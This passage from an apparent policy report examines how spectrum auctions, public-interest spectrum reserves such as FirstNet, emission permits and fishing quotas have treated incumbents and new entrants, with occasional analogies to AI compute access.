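Canada's 2008 set-aside was more successful. Bell, Telus and Rogers had 94% of the mobile market, and the government believed weak competition had made prices higher and mobile phone use lower than in the United States. It auctioned 105 MHz, reserving 40 MHz for companies with less than 10% of national mobile revenue. Winners could not resell the reserved spectrum to the big three for a set period.

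The auction raised C$4.25 billion, almost three times the expected C$1.5 billion, and 12 of the 15 winners met the government's definition of a new entrant. By the end of 2010, four new networks were operating. Wind Mobile, Mobilicity and Public Mobile sold cheaper plans in the large cities, and the cable company Vidéotron served Quebec. Wind had over 250,000 customers by early 2011.

Hyndman and Parmeter tried to estimate what the set-aside had cost. They inferred how much companies valued different combinations of licences from the combinations each had won, assuming that no two winners could have increased their joint profit by swapping licences. They calculated that the licences would have been worth 6.7% to 11.1% more, or at most C$471 million more, if the big three had won them all.

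Canada had about 18.6 million mobile phones in 2006, so if competition cut the average bill by C$1 a month, customers would recoup the C$471 million in just over two years.

The estimate may also overstate the loss to the country, because it measures what licences are worth to companies, and companies value weak competition. In the preferred versions of the model that allow for competition, having fewer rivals accounts for between 4% and 31% of the gain in an extreme case where one company wins every licence. Customers would pay for much of that share.

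The model also does not show that the government lost revenue. According to the 2011 draft, revenue would have been about 10% higher without the set-aside, but Hyndman and Parmeter (2015) describe the 10% in the published version as a loss of total profit. Without the set-aside, three incumbents with no serious challengers might have paid much less than the licences were worth to them, as the Dutch incumbents did.

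In *Regulatory Policy Goals and Spectrum Auction Design*, a report for Telus, Dippon made nearly the opposite complaint. Bidding had exceeded the average prediction by 138%, which Dippon blamed mainly on distortions from the set-aside. Telus had an interest in criticising a rule that excluded it, but the explanation is plausible, because with 40 MHz off limits the big three had to compete harder for the rest.

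The new companies struggled to survive. Telus bought Public Mobile in 2013, which the limit on resale did not prevent because Public Mobile had bought its frequencies in the open part of the auction. The government stopped Telus from buying Mobilicity that year, but Rogers bought it in 2015, after the limit had expired. Shaw, a cable company in western Canada, won reserved licences but gave up its plan to build a network. In 2016 it bought Wind instead and renamed it Freedom Mobile. When Rogers took over Shaw in 2023, Freedom had to be sold, and Vidéotron bought it.

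Vidéotron thus grew from a regional operator into the main challenger to the big three in several provinces. Regulators had to intervene again, fifteen years after the auction, to get this result. If Rogers had kept Freedom, most of the set-aside's effect outside Quebec would have disappeared.

Some evidence suggests that customers benefited. Canada's Competition Bureau told the telecoms regulator in 2019 that the big three charged 35% to 40% less in areas where regional rivals had more than 5.5% of the market. That saving is far larger than the one Hyndman and Parmeter needed to justify the set-aside. But the Bureau compared different parts of the country, and new companies may have chosen to enter where networks were cheaper to build or customers easier to win. Even if competition explains only a quarter of the gap, it lowered prices by about 9%, or more than C$4 on a C$50 monthly bill.

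### Cost, abuse and lasting entry

Credits can pay for themselves. In the autumn of 1994 the FCC gave businesses owned by women and minorities large discounts on paging licences. Ayres and Cramton, in *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, estimated that the discounts increased the government's revenue by $45 million, because established companies had to bid more to beat the subsidised ones. The 10% credit in the table has the same effect.

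The $45 million depends on an estimate of how companies would have bid without the credits. In a shorter article, Ayres and Cramton simply compared the autumn auction with one held that summer, in which the discounts were much smaller. The autumn auction raised $15 million (5%) more after subtracting the subsidies. This is weak evidence by itself, because bidders may have become keener on paging between the two sales. A credit also makes the most money for the government when the favoured firms push up the price and lose, in which case it does not increase competition in the market.

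Discounts have usually been a small share of winning bids. When the FCC sold its first AWS frequencies in 2006, more than half of the winners certified that they were small businesses, according to Converge Digest. The discounts totalled $179 million, or 1.3% of the winning bids, according to the FCC's final results. One bidder, Denali, received just over half of that amount for a single licence.

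Credits are easy to abuse because a percentage discount is worth most to whoever bids most, and small firms can't bid billions without a large backer. The FCC then has to read their contracts to decide who really controls the firm. A set-aside gives large companies a similar reason to use a front, as in the resale of NextWave's licences. Under the FCC's rules for the 2026 auction, a bidder that lost its discount still had to meet all its obligations, which protects the government's money but does less to keep spectrum from sitting idle.

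A cap doesn't require anyone to decide which firms are small enough to qualify for help, so a company has no reason to set up a small one to get it, though it still has a reason to hide its holdings. Britain's limit of one licence per bidder raised the question of how to treat bidders with shared owners, because BT and Securicor jointly owned Cellnet. BT settled the question by buying Securicor's share before the auction.

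A cap can also stay in force after the auction and apply to later purchases, whereas Canada's limit on resale expired. Incumbents tend to resist caps for this reason. According to the Benton Institute's *Spectrum Auction Theory v. Competition Theory*, the FCC had the power to bar the companies with the most spectrum from some auctions but seldom used it, and AT&T supported a move in Congress to take that power away.

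| Auction | Help for entrants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| US C block, 1996 | Reserved block, credits and instalments | NextWave went bankrupt and sold most of its licences to large carriers |
| Britain, 2000 | One of five licences reserved | Three competed until it merged with Vodafone in 2025 |
| Canada, 2008 | 40 of 105 MHz reserved | Vidéotron survived and bought the former Wind; rivals bought the others |
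| US AWS-3, 2015 | Credits of up to 25% | The FCC refused DISH's firms; large carriers bought nearly all the licences they gave up |

The two entrants that lasted longest both had wealthy parent companies. Hutchison could spend £5 billion on a British network before it had any customers, and Vidéotron already sold cable television and internet access across Quebec. Canada and Britain defined a newcomer by its place in the mobile market, so large companies from other industries or countries could qualify openly. The American rules instead favoured small bidders. DISH was new to mobile phones and had enough money to challenge the big carriers, but it could get the discount only by bidding through firms that looked small.

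## Spectrum reserved for education, science and emergency services

Governments have set aside some frequencies for public-interest users such as school districts and fire departments, which could not have outbid Verizon even with a 25% discount. They kept some of these frequencies out of the auctions and reserved others long before auctions began. One reserve is still used for its original purpose after eighty years. In others, commercial companies now use much of the capacity, sometimes because the government planned it that way.

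### Educational radio

In January 1938 the FCC reserved 25 radio channels for educational stations, according to *FM Broadcasting Chronology*. In 1945 it moved FM radio to higher frequencies and reserved 88 to 92 MHz for non-commercial educational stations, according to the educational broadcasters' association (NAEB, 1945). These were the first 20 FM channels, a fifth of the present band. The FCC reserved 242 television channels in 1952 but none on AM radio, according to *Noncommercial Broadcasting*, a legal guide from NAB, the broadcasting industry's trade body.

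The FCC still licenses only non-commercial educational stations in the FM reserve, including those of colleges, public radio and religious groups. Non-commercial educational broadcasters can also apply for channels in the rest of the band.

The reserve has probably lasted because it restricts what a station broadcasts as well as who owns it. A company that can't sell advertisements on a channel has little reason to rent it, so the holders never had commercial tenants who might later want to own the channels. Each station also has listeners who would notice if it closed.

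### How schools came to lease out their frequencies

In 1963 the FCC created a much larger reserve around 2.5 GHz, which schools used to send television lessons to classrooms. Twenty years later it moved some of the channels to commercial operators and let schools lease out spare capacity on the rest. According to the FCC's *Transforming the 2.5 GHz Band* (2018), schools that leased out capacity had to keep 5% of it for education and use each channel for education at least 20 hours a week, or about 12% of the time. Educational users had 114 MHz in 2018, so the 5% amounted to less than 6 MHz.

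The leases became valuable once companies could use these frequencies for mobile internet. Sprint and the firms it absorbed became the main tenants, and T-Mobile took over their leases when it bought Sprint in 2020. By 2019 commercial companies already controlled most of the band through leases, according to Next TV's *FCC Votes to Sunset EBS Band Designation*. (EBS, the Educational Broadband Service, was the reserve's later name.)

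Meanwhile, schools without a licence had almost no way to get one. The FCC stopped processing applications in 1993 and, with a few exceptions, accepted new ones after that only for five days in October 1995. In 2018, some 1,300 schools, colleges and other educational bodies held about 2,200 licences, which covered roughly half the country's area. The frequencies were unassigned in most of the rest, mainly rural land west of the Mississippi.

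In July 2019 the FCC voted to end the reserve. It dropped the educational-use requirement and the limits on leasing, and let commercial companies hold the licences. Existing holders kept their licences and leases, and could now sell the licences to companies. The Republican commissioners wanted the frequencies for 5G, while the Democrats wanted to use them to help pupils without internet access at home.

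The FCC offered the unassigned frequencies to tribal nations first, but only on rural tribal land, according to Mondaq's *FCC Opens the 2.5 GHz Band for 5G Wireless Services*. The National Congress of American Indians objected to that limit. A coalition of schools, libraries and health-care providers asked the FCC to give education a similar opportunity and to restore the old eligibility rule. The FCC rejected these requests in 2020.

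The FCC auctioned the remaining 2.5 GHz spectrum in August 2022. Its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 108 Licenses* (2022) gives the total for 7,872 licences as $427.8 million before discounts and $419.1 million after. Some forecasts had been as high as $3 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *FCC Auction 108 (2.5 GHz) ends with total proceeds << than expected* (2022).

T-Mobile won 91% of the licences and paid 71% of the total. It paid an average of about $43,000 per licence, while the other winners paid about $172,000, though the licences covered very different places. AT&T won none and Verizon only 12. Leasing reserved spectrum had made T-Mobile the strongest bidder for the rest. Telecompetitor's *T-Mobile Wins 91% of Licenses in 2.5 GHz Spectrum Auction* explains that the company already held so much of the band that the remaining pieces were worth far more to it than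 to anyone else.

### Whether leasing helped the schools

On one view, the schools did well. Their frequencies were meant for a kind of television that was going out of date, and few schools could have afforded to build a modern network. Leasing the frequencies earned them an income and gave the public better mobile service. The reserve supported the schools in the way that endowed land can support a university that rents it out instead of teaching on it.

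The other view is that the public purpose had largely disappeared. Companies could use up to 95% of a school's capacity, so it was easy to argue that the frequencies should be commercial. When the reserve ended, schools that had never held a licence got nothing, and the auction money went to the federal government.

Both views have merit because they concern different schools. Schools that had licences by the mid-1990s gained a valuable asset, whatever their needs, and later schools were shut out. This was grandfathering within a class of public-interest users. The FCC could have allowed leasing but set a firm end date for each licence, then offered it to other schools. The companies leasing the frequencies would have had less security, but the income would have reached more schools and no company could have counted on keeping the frequencies.

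### Frequencies on which nobody may transmit

Radio astronomers need a different kind of reserve because they only receive signals. International rules ban all transmission in some bands, including 1,400 to 1,427 MHz, where hydrogen in space emits faint radio waves. An observatory can't lease out spare capacity in such a band, because a tenant's signal would drown out the waves astronomers are trying to detect. The ban also means regulators don't have to judge who deserves access.

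Enforcement depends on national governments, which license the transmitters. A government can keep ground transmitters away from a telescope, but a satellite passes over telescopes in many countries and is usually licensed by only one. Its electronics can also leak radio waves at frequencies it is not supposed to use. As companies launch thousands more satellites, even small leaks can add up.

### How emergency services share a network

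Emergency services need very little capacity on most days and a great deal during a disaster. On 11 September 2001, police and firefighters struggled to communicate because their radios used different frequencies and too many people were trying to use them. In 2012 Congress created the First Responder Network Authority to provide emergency services with a national mobile network, FirstNet. Congress gave the authority 20 MHz of spectrum and $7 billion from spectrum auctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026).

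In 2017 the authority hired AT&T to build and run FirstNet for 25 years. AT&T can sell capacity on the reserved frequencies to its ordinary customers whenever emergency services don't need it. In return, emergency services get priority across AT&T's whole network, including the frequencies the company already owned.

The network recognises FirstNet devices and gives them access first. According to Bratcher in *Experience FirstNet*, if a cell site is full, the network makes room by moving ordinary customers to other frequencies or briefly disconnecting them. This process, called pre-emption, is automatic and never interrupts a 911 call. An engineer explained in Urgent Communications' *Panelists note public-safety benefits in LTE standard* that most ordinary customers would notice slower data rather than a lost connection.

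Bratcher, the authority's chief technology officer, gives the example of police in Derry, New Hampshire. When 3,300 students and their teachers left the local high school each afternoon, officers starting the evening shift sometimes could not get online for hours. The problem ended after the department switched to FirstNet.

Only "primary" users, such as police, firefighters and ambulance crews, can displace others automatically. "Extended primary" users, such as power companies and hospitals, get priority, but a primary user can displace them. During an incident, an authorised manager can give an extended primary user primary status for up to 48 hours, and renew it for up to 30 days. Nobody can cancel this status before it expires, according to *Five Top Things to Know About FirstNet Central*, a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

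Suppose a cell site can carry 100 video streams, and firefighters need 30 of them for ten days a year. If the government reserved 30 streams permanently, they would stand idle 97% of the time. If firefighters instead had priority over the public, the public could use 70 streams during those ten days and all 100 for the rest of the year. If the firefighters unexpectedly needed 50, they could have them, whereas a fixed reserve would limit them to 30.

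In the earlier example, the provider lost $4.2 million a year by keeping 100 chips idle for an evaluator. Giving the evaluator priority instead could also recover much of that money, if other customers accepted that they might have to stop at short notice. A phone can usually switch frequencies in a moment, but a company training a model would need to save its progress and find other chips.

### What the government and AT&T paid

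The authority agreed to pay AT&T $6.5 billion and had paid almost all of it by early 2026. AT&T agreed to spend about $40 billion on the network over the life of the contract. It must also pay the authority $18 billion in fees, of which about $3 billion will cover the authority's running costs and $15 billion will go back into the network, according to Urgent Communications' *FirstNet buildout on Band 14 spectrum will be completed this year*. Most or all of that $15 billion will probably return to AT&T as payment for improvements.

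AT&T therefore got cash, valuable frequencies and a large group of customers. It was the only competitive bidder, so the authority had no rival offer to compare with these terms. Emergency services still have to buy their own subscriptions, and can choose similar services from Verizon or T-Mobile. Verizon launched its own public-safety network in 2018, about a year after AT&T won the contract. Neither Verizon nor T-Mobile has the reserved spectrum, but departments can switch to them if FirstNet serves them badly.

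Emergency services may need more than priority access, because priority is useless when the network itself fails. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Was Not Always Available to First Responders* found that after the 2023 wildfires on Maui, it took up to 11 days to restore even temporary service at some cell sites. Maui's fire department was not using FirstNet devices at the time, though its chief has said it is now adopting them. In April 2026, the inspector general's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of Service Availability* found that the authority's checks on availability covered only a fraction of cell sites.

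### Who checks the users

AT&T and a company it hires decide who is eligible for FirstNet. AT&T has a financial reason to be generous, because under its contract it earns money for connecting enough public-safety devices and owes penalties, up to $3 billion over the life of the contract, if it connects too few.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of User Eligibility* (2026) found that the authority did not regularly check AT&T's eligibility decisions. In a list of users from October 2024, about 96,000 records had an agency name that was wrong, missing or not clearly linked to public safety. One seemed to belong to a church and another to a dermatology business, and some were listed only as "Unknown".

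A bad record doesn't prove that a user is ineligible, and the network had almost 6 million connected devices. But the authority struggled to find out more. It asked AT&T about 143 users and was still waiting for some answers seven months later. For 125 of the users, AT&T replied that it had approved them properly but had the wrong agency name. The authority then looked for supporting documents for 19 users and found none for nine. In some cases the checking company had verified the user instantly against a database and kept no documents.

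FirstNet Authority's *When law enforcement needs help* is more reassuring. It describes regular reviews of extended users and says these users have no effect on primary users' access. That is plausible if AT&T classifies everyone correctly, because primary users such as firefighters can displace extended users such as a power company's staff. The claim fails if someone wrongly gets primary status. The inspector general also warned that ineligible users could affect performance at individual cell sites.

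Even a correct list may include more people than Congress intended. AT&T's policy allows some users in broadcasting, education and transport. The National Sheriffs' Association and a group of big-city police chiefs asked the authority what percentage of users were not first responders. Arizona's trucking association supports wider access because it helps companies reach their drivers after a disaster. Both positions are reasonable, but AT&T gains from each new class of users, so it should not decide who qualifies.

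Sharing AT&T's network also made FirstNet harder to inspect. In 2026 the inspector general wanted to test FirstNet's defences by imitating a known group of Chinese hackers. AT&T worried that this could disrupt a network that emergency services depend on, and the two sides could not agree on terms. AT&T also declined to share the results of tests it had commissioned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture* (2026) traces the problem to the 2012 law, which required the authority to use existing commercial equipment as far as was economical. (NPSBN is FirstNet's official name.) This saved the government from building a separate network, but it meant the inspector general needed AT&T's agreement to run the test, much as an outside evaluator needs a developer's permission to test a closed AI model.

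The contract could have reduced these problems at little cost by giving the authority direct access to eligibility records from the start and stating clearly that government inspectors could run their own security tests. The authority did not even require AT&T to hand over its eligibility policy until July 2024, more than seven years after signing the contract. Such terms are much harder to add once AT&T has the spectrum and most of the money.

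### The 2027 deadline

Congress set the authority to expire on 22 February 2027. AT&T's contract runs until 2042, and no other agency would automatically take over enforcing it. The authority's spectrum licence also depends on Congress renewing the authority's mandate.

The House passed a bill in April 2026 to extend the authority until 2037 and give the Commerce Department more control over it. The Fraternal Order of Police opposes this change because first responders sit on the authority's board. The Senate had not acted by mid-November, according to *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026). In August, the National Sheriffs' Association (2026) told senators that it wanted FirstNet to continue but that the model "has not worked as envisioned".

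The deadline has given these groups a chance to demand changes. Critics of the FM reserve rarely get that chance, because the reserve has no expiry date. But the deadline puts more pressure on the authority than on AT&T. If Congress misses it, AT&T will still have a contract and a working network, while about 31,000 public-safety agencies and organisations will not know who is supposed to make the company keep its promises.

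## Emission permits and fishing quotas given to existing users

Governments usually cap pollution or fishing only after an industry has grown up, and the companies already in it expect a share of what the cap allows. Many governments have given these companies nearly all the permits or quotas for free. This is grandfathering, as with airport slots, but economists argue that it may harm newcomers less than it seems to. If companies can trade their permits freely, the permits should end up with whoever can make the most money from them.

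### Why a free permit still has a cost

Under a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions and issues permits for that amount, usually one per tonne. Companies must hand in enough permits to cover their emissions, and they can buy or sell permits. A company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, so using a free permit costs the company as much as using one it bought.

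Suppose the government has 100 permits to hand out, each covering one tonne of emissions, and the market price of a permit is $50. For every tonne it emits, an incumbent's old plant makes $40 before the cost of permits, and an entrant's new plant would make $60. Either could use all 100 permits. If the incumbent gets them free, it can make $4,000 by running its plant or $5,000 by selling the permits, so it sells. The entrant pays $5,000 for the permits and makes $6,000 by using them, leaving it with $1,000.

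| Who gets the permits first | Who produces | Incumbent's gain | Entrant's gain | Government's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, free | Entrant | $5,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Entrant, free | Entrant | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Highest bidder, at auction | Entrant | $0 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The new plant runs and the old one closes no matter who is given the permits. Economists call this the independence property, meaning that the first allocation changes who gains financially but not who produces. In a 2011 review, the economists Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins found that it held in some permit markets but not others.

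### What stops permits from reaching newcomers

The example assumes that the entrant can find $5,000. If it has to borrow the money for a year at 25% interest, the $1,250 in interest is more than the entrant's profit, so it stays out. An incumbent with free permits doesn't need the loan.

Trading also costs money. Moving the permits from the old plant to the new one creates a gain of $2,000. If brokers, lawyers and the search for a seller cost $2,500, no price makes the sale worthwhile, and the old plant keeps running. Many of these costs are the same for a small deal as for a large one, so they are hardest on small companies.

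An incumbent may also refuse to sell to a competitor, as some airlines did with slots. Keeping a competitor out this way is harder in a nationwide permit market, because the competitor can buy from any other company, including one in a different industry. The incumbent would need to control a large share of all permits, whereas an airline only needs to control the slots at one airport.

The result no longer holds if the government cancels a plant's free permits when the plant closes. The incumbent then can't close its plant and sell all 100 permits. It can make $4,000 by running at full output or, if ten permits' worth of output counts as staying open, make $400 from that output and sell the other 90 permits for $4,500. Either way, the old plant stays open to keep its free permits, much as airlines run some flights to keep a slot.

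Free permits for new plants have the opposite fault. A plant that would make only $30 per tonne of emissions isn't worth running when permits cost $50 a tonne. But if its owner can get free permits only by building and running it, the plant may still be profitable to build. A reserve of free permits for newcomers can therefore attract companies whose plants aren't worth running at the market price of permits.

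### The American sulphur dioxide market

In 1990 Congress created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, limited the 263 dirtiest large generating units to a combined total of about 5.7 million tons a year. A second phase extended the cap to nearly all power plants in 2000.

Plants got permits according to the fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987. In the first phase, the basic formula gave them enough for 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in that fuel. A plant that had burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 50,000 permits a year. Owners who closed a plant kept its permits and could sell them, so they had no reason to keep a plant open just for the permits. A company that started planning a power plant after 1990 generally had to buy its permits.

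This allocation was valuable to the utilities and helped the law pass. Joskow and Schmalensee's *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* simulated a congressional vote on the allocation and found that it would probably have beaten the plausible alternatives.

Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996) explain in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* that independent power producers and utilities in fast-growing states feared that existing utilities would hoard permits, or that state regulators would discourage sales. Congress responded by adding two reserves to the bill. The government would hold back about 2.8% of the permits each year and auction them. It would also offer 25,000 permits a year at a fixed price of $1,500 each, adjusted for inflation. If companies wanted more than that, independent producers building new plants would come first.

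The auctions cost the incumbents very little, because the government returned the revenue to the utilities whose permits it had sold. The utilities lost only the power to decide who bought those permits, so the reserve was much cheaper for them than a set-aside whose proceeds go to the treasury.

The auctions were less convenient for newcomers than they could have been. Someone building a power plant needs permits for decades, and Senate staff wanted to sell bundles covering many years. House staff, who represented states likely to sell permits, wanted to make buyers acquire each year's permits separately, hoping for a "feeding frenzy" that would raise prices. The House version won. The main auction sold permits for immediate use and permits that a buyer could first use seven years later.

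### Whether the reserve mattered

Companies began trading in 1992, and private sales soon dwarfed the auctions.

| Period | Sold at government auctions | Sold privately | Auctions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 1993 | 150,010 | 130,000 | 54% |
| April 1993 to March 1994 | 176,200 | 226,384 | 44% |
| April 1994 to March 1995 | 176,400 | 1,466,996 | 11% |
| April 1995 to March 1996 | 275,000 | 4,917,560 | 5% |

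The private figures are minimums, because companies could delay registering a sale until they needed the permits. They exclude transfers within a company.

The auctions were most useful at the start, when nobody knew what a permit was worth. Forecasters had expected prices of $250 to $350 in the first phase, and the first two private sales with published prices were for $265 and $300. The first auction, in March 1993, cleared at $131. Private prices then fell towards the auction price, and by March 1995 the two were almost the same. The early auctions may also have stopped some utilities from buying expensive pollution-control equipment that made sense only at the forecast prices.

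Nobody had bought from the $1,500-a-ton reserve by 1996, and the government announced that it would end the reserve. A plant that emitted 5,000 tons a year would have paid $7.5 million there, compared with $650,000 at the March 1995 auction price of $130 a ton. But a reserve like this insures against a market in which nobody will sell, so the lack of buyers doesn't show that it was a bad idea.

In 1998 the same economists concluded in *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* that the market had become reasonably efficient by mid-1994 and that the auctions were a small part of it. Schmalensee had worked on the policy for the Bush administration, which had wanted to rely on private trade from the start, but the figures support the conclusion. Newcomers had little need for a reserve because they could buy permits from almost any utility.

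However, the reserve never faced a real shortage. Prices fell to about $80 by mid-1996, apparently in large part because cheap low-sulphur coal from Wyoming made it easier to cut emissions, so utilities had permits to spare. They would have had more reason to hoard if permits had been scarce and rising in price. The study also counted permits rather than new power plants, so it can't show whether any newcomer gave up for lack of permits.

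Law students and environmental groups did depend on the auctions, because they wanted to buy single permits and brokers and utilities would not deal in such small amounts. In the 1995 auction, the eight highest bidders were student groups. Seven bought one permit each and the other bought five, for between $150 and $350 per permit. Their purchases had no effect on the market, but they show that a public sale can serve buyers too small for private sellers to bother with, such as the customers who could not rent a single server from the largest neoclouds in 2026.

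### Exemptions that owners could not sell

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had already favored many of the power plants that later received free permits. It set strict limits for new plants and left most existing ones to weaker state rules. From 1977, an old plant could lose its exemption if its owner modified it enough to raise its emissions. Owners therefore had reason to avoid major improvements or to describe them as routine maintenance, and the government later sued several utilities over whether their projects were routine.

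An exemption belongs to a particular plant, so its owner can't sell it and loses it when the plant closes. Suppose an old plant produces electricity for $35 a megawatt-hour and a new one could produce it for $30. If the new plant needs pollution controls that add $8, its electricity costs $38 and the old plant stays open. If the law also required the old plant to install controls, and these added $12, its electricity would cost $47 and the new plant would replace it. A rule that applies only to new plants can therefore increase pollution by keeping the dirtiest plants open longer.

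Stavins made this argument about environmental rules in general, and the legal scholars Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz made it about the Clean Air Act. The economist Garth Heutel studied decisions to replace coal-fired boilers and found that the exemption encouraged owners to keep old ones running. Some old plants would have kept running under any rule, because their owners had already paid for them and coal was cheap.

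Free permits are usually better for newcomers than exemptions. Both reward companies for having arrived first, but an owner with an exemption has to keep its plant to benefit, while one who can sell its permits makes money by closing an inefficient plant. This difference disappears if owners lose their permits when they close a plant.

### The European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 and at first gave companies nearly all their permits for free. Power companies then raised their prices as though they had paid for the permits, as the theory predicts. If permits trade at €20 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour uses €18 worth of permits for each megawatt-hour it generates. If coal plants set the market price, electricity becomes €18 per megawatt-hour more expensive, and a company with free permits keeps the €18 as profit.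 These windfall profits caused a public outcry.

The EU largely stopped giving free emission permits for generating electricity in 2013. *Transitional Community-wide rules for harmonised free allocation*, the 2009 article of EU law that made the change, bars free permits for generators, with some exceptions. Ten lower-income countries could keep giving them to their power companies for a time. Factories still got many of their permits free because the EU feared that they would otherwise move production abroad.

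Free permits have therefore lasted much longer than the outcry might suggest. From 2013 to 2025, the EU gave away 9.23 billion permits and auctioned 8.78 billion, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). The Commission expected free permits to cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average from 2026 to 2030, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*.

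### How a new factory gets permits

The EU used to give factories free permits in proportion to their past emissions. It now sets a benchmark for each product, starting from the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of plants, and multiplies it by each factory's past output. If the benchmark is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, a factory that made 100,000 tonnes gets about 70,000 permits. That is enough for a new factory that matches the benchmark, but an old one that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of product has to buy another 30,000.

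New factories get their free permits from a reserve. The current EU rules (EUR-Lex, 2024) stocked it with free permits left over from before 2021, plus 200 million from a separate reserve used to stabilize the market. Up to 200 million permits return to that separate reserve if they are unused by the end of 2030. New power plants, like existing ones, get no free permits for the electricity they generate.

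The reserve also changes as existing factories close, shrink or grow. When a factory closes, its free permits go into the reserve. If a factory's output, averaged over two years, rises or falls by more than 15%, its allocation changes too. A factory that cuts output by 20% might give up about a fifth of its permits. One that expands by 20% can get more from the reserve, which newcomers also draw on.

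This use-it-or-lose-it rule is gentler than the one for airport slots, under which an airline that uses just under 80% of a series of slots loses the whole series. A factory producing 79% of its earlier output loses only about the share of permits it stopped using. Its owner still has some reason to keep output just within the 15% limit, and still loses all the permits by closing the factory.

The EU also helps newcomers through its Innovation Fund, which spends the proceeds from selling hundreds of millions of permits on new low-carbon technology. Ordinary grants can cover up to 60% of a project's relevant costs, and no project may take more than 15% of the permits available. Established companies can win these grants too, but a start-up can spend the cash on equipment or staff, whereas free permits are useful only once it has a plant to run or a buyer for them.

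### Whether free permits changed emissions

The EU's switch to auctions in 2013 gave economists a good test of the independence property. If the property holds, power companies that lost their free permits should have emitted as much as similar companies that kept some. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compared emissions in countries that had switched with emissions in countries that had an exception. Overall, losing free permits made no clear difference to emissions, and companies bought more permits to replace the free ones.

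Small emitters seemed to be an exception, cutting their emissions by an estimated 19% after losing their free permits, perhaps because trading was costly for them or because they had treated free permits as worthless. They accounted for too little of the sector's pollution to affect the overall result.

Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)* and found that the result for small emitters depended on the cutoff for "small". Zaklan had used the lowest quarter of companies. With the lowest 20% or 30%, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Coiffard and colleagues agreed that the data did not contradict the independence property overall, but found the estimates too imprecise to confirm it.

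They also found a problem with the comparison. Only about a fifth of the companies in the countries that had switched received no free permits after 2012. Many of the others still got some for producing heat. When they classified companies by the permits each one received, most of the estimates changed sign. The companies that lost the most free permits then seemed to emit more than the others, which is hard to explain as an effect of losing them.

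A Berlin School of Economics summary of Zaklan's paper suggests that governments can use free permits to win political support without distorting the market much, at least in similar conditions. That is a fair reading for large power companies. But the study followed companies already in business, so it can't show how many others stayed out because they would have had to buy permits that their competitors received free.

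Factories give more cause for doubt. The European Commission says in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that free permits, worth €255 billion since 2013, have "not been conducive to driving transformational change" in industries such as steel, cement and chemicals. An evaluation for the proposal found that power companies had probably done more to cut emissions than factories. But power companies also had subsidies for renewable energy, and making steel without coal is harder than replacing a coal plant with wind turbines. Still, the rules for factories also break the theory's conditions, because a factory's free permits depend on its output and disappear if it closes.

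### The EU's plans in 2026

The EU is phasing out free permits for some products. It is introducing a levy on the carbon in imported goods such as steel and cement, which reduces the need to protect European producers with free permits. Under the current law, makers of these goods get 97.5% of their usual free permits in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and none from 2034.

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed to slow this down. Makers of these goods would keep some free permits until 2038, and free permits for industry in general would continue beyond 2030, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). In return, a company would have to invest the full value of its free permits in cutting emissions within the EU. The EU's institutions aim to agree on the reform in early 2027.

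The condition would make free permits less of a gift, because a company could no longer simply pass their value on to its shareholders. But its effect depends on how much companies would have invested anyway. A company that had already planned €50 million of suitable investment could collect €50 million of permits without changing its plans.

Critics object to the plan as a whole, which WWF and other analysts estimate would add about 2 billion tonnes of emissions (Dwyer, 2026, *Q&A*). The plan would also lower the cap more slowly, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the free permits alone. The episode shows how hard it is to take free permits away, even when the law sets an end date.

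### Fishing quotas and consolidation

Fishing quotas work much like emission permits. Regulators set a limit on the total catch and give each holder a percentage of it, which the holder can usually sell. Before quotas, crews raced to catch as much as possible before the total catch reached the limit and the season closed. In some areas of Alaska's halibut fishery, the season had shrunk to openings of a day or two. After quotas began there in 1995, holders could fish at any time in a season of about eight months.

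Alaska's regulators gave the halibut quota to people who had owned or leased fishing boats and landed fish in the late 1980s and 1990. Crew members generally got nothing, though many had spent their careers in the fishery. Grandfathering thus disadvantaged some insiders as well as newcomers, and which insiders lost out depended on the records the regulators chose to count.

Many of the first holders then sold their quotas, and fewer boats caught the same amount of fish. This was partly intended, because the race had attracted far more boats than the fishery needed. Halibut don't become scarcer when more efficient boats catch the same amount, so the independence property can hold for the fish even if a village loses its fleet.

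The seller has no reason to consider all of that loss. Suppose a quota is worth $450,000 to a fisherman in a small village and $500,000 to a company in a city. The company buys it and gains up to $50,000. If the village also loses $200,000 in wages and business for its fish plant, the sale causes a net loss. The fisherman's children would have to buy a quota at the market price to take up fishing, which their parent had entered for free.

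Alaska tried to slow this process by limiting how much quota one person could hold. It generally let only the original recipients and people with at least 150 days' experience in commercial fishing buy quota for the smaller boats. It also required most later buyers to be on board when their fish were caught. These rules kept quota in the hands of working fishermen better than an open market would have, but they didn't tie it to any village or make it cheaper.

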